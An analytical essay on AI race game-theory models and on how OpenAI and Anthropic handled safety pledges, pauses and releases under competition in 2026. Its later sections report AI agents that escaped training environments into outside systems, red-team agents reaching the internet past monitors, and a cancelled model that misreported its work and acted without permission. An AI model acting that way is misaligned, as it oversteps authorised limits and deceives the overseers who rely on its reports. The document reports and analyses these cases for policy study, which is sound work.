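*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each company splits its resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total resources are divided among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

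Once the number of companies passes a threshold, they race even though each expects building AGI to leave it worse off. Suppose a company would gain 40 from winning safely and lose 100 in a disaster, whoever caused it, and the chance of disaster is 30%. Its expected payoff from winning is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 100 = −2. If a rival wins with an equally dangerous system, the company faces the same risk without the chance of a gain, so its expected payoff is −30. It would prefer that nobody build AGI, but dropping out wouldn't stop its rivals, so it tries to win. Dziuda gave this reason for racing, "Because other firms are racing," in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

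The model complicates the case for restricting compute. In it, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few companies they also lower the chance of disaster, because enough of them go into safety. When there are many companies, extra resources raise that chance. Nobody knows whether five or ten real developers would count as few or many.

### Slowing down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange because the race metaphor doesn't fit two people who would both prefer to stop.

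Game theorists distinguish a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, from a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019, without a formal model, that AI companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust one another, if they share the gains from success and the losses from failure, and if they would lose little by cooperating when others don't. Companies and governments can partly change all of these conditions.

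*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when each situation applies. Two companies choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, somewhere in between. As long as the more advanced company stays behind the safety line there is no danger, and beyond it a disaster can end both companies' profits for good. A company's profits grow at a rate α from its own full-speed progress and shrink at a rate β from its rival's. Two thresholds then decide what happens:

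- If the risk of disaster from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is worth it even when both companies do it, and they can't sustain a joint slowdown.
- If the risk is above (1 − g)α, a company does better to slow down for a while even against a rival that never will, so permanent all-out racing can't last.
- Between the two, either outcome can sustain itself. Both companies prefer to go at the pace of safety together, but neither gains by doing so alone.

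Suppose a company's own full-speed progress adds 60 percentage points a year to its profit growth, its rival's takes away 40, and safety advances at half full speed. The thresholds are then 0.1 and 0.3, which correspond to chances of disaster of about 10% and 26% a year. The inputs are invented, but the example shows how much danger companies might accept. The companies in this model count only their own lost profits, and they would slow down at a lower risk if they also cared about harm to everybody else.

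Hidden progress makes the middle case harder to sustain. If a company's internal models stay secret for six months, it can break an agreement and race for that long before its rival notices. With safety advancing at half speed, this gives it a lasting lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators, such as METR, who work inside a company.

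Openness could hurt in Armstrong's model, but it helps here because companies that can watch each other can also respond to each other. This seems closer to the real situation, in which developers release new models every few months and can change course between releases. But in *Racing to Ruin*, where a company that stops can't restart, faster news of a rival's decision can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh also find that both companies race until disaster strikes if they hardly trust each other to be rational.

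### An experiment with people

Evidence about how people behave in such a race is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put participants in pairs and had each choose between safe and unsafe development every round. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised that player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Races lasted at least five rounds, and after that each extra round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

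The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict what they chose. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people, and the clearest was imitation. In the fullest version of the analysis, a player whose opponent had just made an unsafe choice had about 1.8 times the odds of making one too.

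The finding in the title is weaker. Players who were ahead made fewer unsafe choices only when both players had just chosen safely, and that result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Every pair played a competitive game, so the experiment can't show what the same people would have done without a rival. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in the other models affects everyone.

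### Is there only one winner?

In nearly all of these models, whoever finishes first wins a large prize. Real developers seldom stay ahead for long. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best AI models score nearly the same on some tests, and researchers take their know-how with them when they change companies. Both companies also have plenty of paying customers, so a developer has been able to do well commercially without being first.

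In Armstrong's formula, a smaller gap between first and second prize works like lower enmity, which makes the leader safer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the same quantity adjustable, with a payoff of 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. It also lets luck decide the winner, so that the frontrunner's chance of winning when both sides hold back is:

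1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and σ is the uncertainty about how the technology will develop. With a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner's chance is 88% if σ is 0.1 and 55% if σ is 1.

Quick catching up also shortens leads, however, so it does not make a race safe. If it cuts the enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 and the lead from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety level rises only from 0.4 to 0.5. If the lead shrinks proportionally more than the enmity, safety gets worse.

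People who expect a single winner reply that the past is a poor guide, because once AI can do most AI research, a lead of a few months might grow too fast for anyone to close. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats this possibility as a key issue and warns that fear of it could lead otherwise responsible people to cut corners. This reply has some force, since a company that wrongly believes second place is worthless will take the same risks as one that is right.

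### Customers and courts

The simplest models leave out some of the reasons that a developer selling products has to be careful. Few firms would keep paying for an agent that had deleted their files, and a court might make the developer compensate them. Preventing ordinary faults like these helps a developer to compete.

But this protection is weakest against the most serious dangers. Customers can't avoid a risk they don't know about, and some of the danger comes from models that a company uses internally before it sells them. A court also can't collect more than a company owns. If a developer worth $1 trillion risks causing $10 trillion of harm, at least nine-tenths of the possible loss falls on other people. Sales rise and fall with each new model, which shows that customers also pay for capability and so reward speed too. Liability probably makes today's agents more reliable but does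 little to prevent the disasters that the race models describe.

### Does talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that describing AI as a race could itself undermine cooperation on safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that a country or company that races makes its opponents more likely to race, and so loses some of the advantage it hoped for.

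One reply is that the contest is real whatever people call it. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed contracts for compute that they can pay for only if they keep winning customers. Under Fudenberg and Koh's thresholds, both sides could be right. If companies see little danger, they will race regardless of how people talk about it. If they see a moderate danger, the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do, and a chief executive who announces that rivals will never slow down can help make that true. The experiment can't settle the question because it had no comparison group that played the same game without the language of a race.

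### Predictions to check against conduct

Armstrong's model predicts that developers will put less effort into safety when leads narrow. An outsider could compare how long companies test their models before release, or what share of compute they give to safety research, in months when the top two are level and months when one is well ahead. Shorter tests alone would be weak evidence, because a company may have automated them. Executives also respond to the lead they believe they have, which depends on unreleased models. Stafford's model predicts nearly the opposite for bitter rivals. In that model, corner-cutting is worst at a capable company that is still behind, and it decreases once that company has caught up.

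In Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, companies hold back only when their rivals do too. A company that slowed down while an equally advanced competitor raced on should soon speed up again. If it held back for a year anyway, either it thought the danger was above the upper threshold or it cared about more than profit. But even when both companies are cooperating in this model, the one behind keeps racing until it draws level and only then slows down, so a follower that carries on during a leader's pause has not yet refused to cooperate.

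Public statements are a poorer test than either. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that a company may support rules for the whole industry because they would ease the pressure to sacrifice safety, so a company can consistently call for regulation while spending billions on the race. A company's willingness to let outsiders inspect its unreleased models would be more informative, since a company that planned to break an agreement to slow down would need to hide them.

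## What companies have done under competition

Most race models predict that developers take less care when rivals are a threat. Companies' written policies fit that prediction better than their conduct does. OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 changed their safety policies to take careless rivals into account. But in the summer and autumn of 2026, while competing hard for customers, both companies stopped some of their training, and OpenAI cancelled a model it had been about to release. Accidents preceded those decisions and may explain them better than any change in competition.

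### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for preventing catastrophes, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the promise as requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

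Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry list unilaterally because of a "collective action problem". It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for pressure it expected. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

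Rivalry is only part of the longer explanation that Anthropic (2026) published the same day. The company had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the end. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and feared that some future requirements would be impossible for one company to meet, citing a RAND report that called the strictest standard of security against state hackers "currently not possible". A company with no rivals would still have had trouble with the tests and the security standard, so competition is unlikely to be the only cause.

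The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but he would rather it do so openly than break them quietly just before a release (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

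Anthropic replaced the pledge with three narrower promises that depend on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
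| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong protections | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when a company would lose the most by keeping a promise to delay. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead in such a race largely by pointing to the risks that other developers already impose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect most of the directors, must explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, with some redactions, so outsiders may be able to see when it relies on this argument. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible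 Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, kept the appendix on competitors.

The definition of a highly capable model may soon matter. METR estimated in October that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, though it measured this against a different period.

Companies also copy one another's precautions. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's since 2023, and Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". But companies can copy exemptions just as easily, and OpenAI had written one for cases where rivals are careless ten months before Anthropic changed its policy.

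### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for rating dangerous capabilities and deciding what protections they need. In April 2025, the company added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that its own safeguards could achieve less once such a release had made the world more dangerous. Before making a change, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had risen, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

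This reasoning works better for some dangers than for others. If a rival's model already helps anyone make a biological weapon, a criminal whom OpenAI turns away can go to the rival, so OpenAI's refusal prevents less harm. But if the danger is that an agent will break into other people's computers on its own, a second badly controlled agent adds to the damage from the first. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out an adjustment in that case, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

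The clause shows that OpenAI wanted the freedom to respond to a less careful competitor, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has lowered a safeguard.

### The pauses of 2026

From July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers disclosed that their agents had gained access to outside organisations' systems during testing or training. Several pauses followed, mostly in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards it for good results. Axios reported OpenAI's August pause, and Anthropic described its own in a post on 31 August.

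| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it intended to release | Two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |

OpenAI's September pause began after a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September, but the Press Trust of India gives 20 September, which fits an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October. OpenAI then set teams of agents to look for ways out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents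 found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

When OpenAI resumed training, it kept a lasting restriction on internet access. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company wrote that the responsible approach was "to conduct frontier model training with no internet access". This could put OpenAI at a disadvantage if rivals train on the live web. The restriction is therefore better evidence of caution than the pause, since any software company might stop work for 11 days to fix a serious security fault.

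OpenAI appears to have announced the restart only on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. According to NDTV, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems the day before. A rival that had slowed down in response to OpenAI's pause could have held back for most of October while OpenAI was already training again.

### Cancelling one model and releasing the next

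On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns*, 2026).

Vlădescu (2026), in *OpenAI susține că amână lansarea unui nou model*, relays more of Jain's explanation from The Wall Street Journal. The model was better than GPT-6 Astra at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse on tests of whether it did what people wanted. It was not always honest about what it had done, carried on without asking permission, and sometimes used outside services when this might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and preventing it from giving up too easily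 on hard tasks.

OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to hold the model back, since few employers would want an agent that oversteps its instructions and hides it. It was also under legal and political pressure. Florida was asking a court to stop the company from developing new models without more safeguards, and an Australian government committee was about to question one of its executives, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

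Even so, the decision came at a bad time for OpenAI competitively. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, and OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it has often launched products, was the next day. Of all the decisions in 2026, this is the clearest sign that a developer will give up a competitive advantage because of how a model behaves. The sacrifice was limited, because OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. On the day of the announcement, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that this older model carried out cyberattacks in simulations significantly more often than its predecessors. The institute had switched off OpenAI's protective filters for the test, so customers were using a more restricted version.

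OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the two companies are battling for business customers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a score 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI also cut its token prices by 20%.

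GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, meaning it can speed up the development of new AI. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters as a result. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest* reports that a version for ordinary chat followed about a week later, at first only for paying customers. So the cancellation delayed a new Astra by several weeks, and OpenAI responded to the higher danger rating by adding safeguards rather than delaying the release further.

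### Calls to slow down together

In June 2026, Anthropic published a post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark arguing that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. 杨, in *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因，呼吁全球暂缓前沿AI研发*, reports that they thought a pause would be harder to verify than a nuclear treaty, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. They also warned that whoever carried on while others stopped might take the lead. On the same day, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said that stock markets were well suited to funding a business that needs so much capital.

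In July, employees in the industry issued a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed with the call and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models.

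Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports the company's explanation that it wanted to slow down future models able to automate AI research completely, not present ones. The explanation is consistent with the release, but it also suits the company, because the restraint would begin only with a model that nobody yet sells. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of the warnings might be marketing before the companies sold shares. AI shares fell sharply after Amodei's call, which is some evidence against that motive.

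On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop its models, so a signatory could comply fully and still race.

In its response to the accord, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place". The AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin put this on a list of the company's retreats, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but he stands by the underlying strategy. He thinks a careful company has far more influence on the others when it is at the frontier. But every developer can believe that it is the careful company, and if they all do, none will let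 another get ahead.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic's prospectus is in some ways better evidence than an essay, because investors can sue over false statements in it. But lawyers also list every danger they can think of in the risk section to protect the company from such suits, so an admission there is not a statement of what the company plans to do.

Mowshowitz reads the document as saying that Anthropic will bring in the outside evaluators but will not slow down alone. The company warns investors that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic wrote in an earlier draft that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive.

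A pause would worry investors because, according to its accounts, Anthropic earned more than 80% of its latest quarter's revenue from models less than six months old. A six-month pause wouldn't necessarily cost it 80% of its sales, since customers who switch to each new Claude model might keep using the old one if there were nothing newer. They would be much more likely to leave if OpenAI released something better during the pause, so the cost depends heavily on whether rivals pause too.

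Safety research also competes with other work for compute. Anthropic calls this research "resource-intensive" and says its returns are unclear, according to the Hindustan Times article *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the compute for AI research went to safety. A single week can't show whether competition has reduced that share.

David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that its models' abilities could outpace its safety work. Sharma (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that investors should test whether the people who can pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target. Anthropic had not yet faced that test as a public company when he wrote.

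### What researchers can demand

Researchers who are hard to replace have some power to demand more caution from their employers, especially if many act together. The strongest example of such collective pressure is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within five days. However, they were not asking for more caution, and many of them had shares to sell.

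One person has much less influence. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, before his shares had vested, and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the risk that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at over 10%, according to Dagens PS. Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon left, and its title echoed the employees' letter from July. Staff may have influenced him, but he had already been warning about AI for years.

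Critics inside a company can also lose their jobs. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, accusing him of leaking information. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the document he shared was harmless, and that he had earlier received a warning for sending the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI has said it did not dismiss him for raising security concerns. Whichever account is right, colleagues who saw the dismissal might hesitate to raise similar concerns.

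Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives staff some formal protection. They can report breaches anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use contracts that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Most staff can also read the full risk reports, so they can object if the public version is misleading. Anthropic's prospectus describes a special class of shares that lets employees vote on certain matters. But by Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so these votes could either strengthen or weaken checks on the company.

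Resigning also does little to slow the field if the researcher joins another frontier developer. Researchers' bargaining power may not last either, because staff whose work a model can do will find it harder to make demands. By Anthropic's measure, Claude already "leads" 26% of the company's AI development work.

### Caution with and without a lead

Companies tend to explain these decisions in ways that make them look good. Anthropic looks better if careless rivals forced it to drop its pledge than if it found the pledge inconvenient, and OpenAI looks better if it stopped GPT-6.1 Astra for moral reasons than if it did so because the model was a poor product and a lawsuit was pending. Every frontier developer has rivals, so no comparison can show what either company would have done without competition.

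The timing suggests that accidents caused the pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic were competing at least as hard in September as in February, so they didn't become more careful because the race had eased. The break-ins gave them new evidence of danger, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company slows down if the danger is high enough, even if its rival won't. Fear of courts and regulators would also have made them slow down. Competition may still have done harm, because without it the pauses might have been longer, or the companies might have secured their systems before the accidents.

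A better comparison is between one company's behaviour with a lead and without one. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei said that Anthropic first had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it offered them to a limited group of partners for defensive work. He thought Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by waiting. By September that lead had gone, OpenAI's Astra was selling well, and, days after calling for a slowdown, Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

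This is what Armstrong's model predicts, but two releases are very little evidence. By September the stronger cyber protections existed, so Anthropic had less reason to wait. It was also short of compute in 2026 and might have struggled to offer Mythos to everyone in the spring even if it had wanted to.
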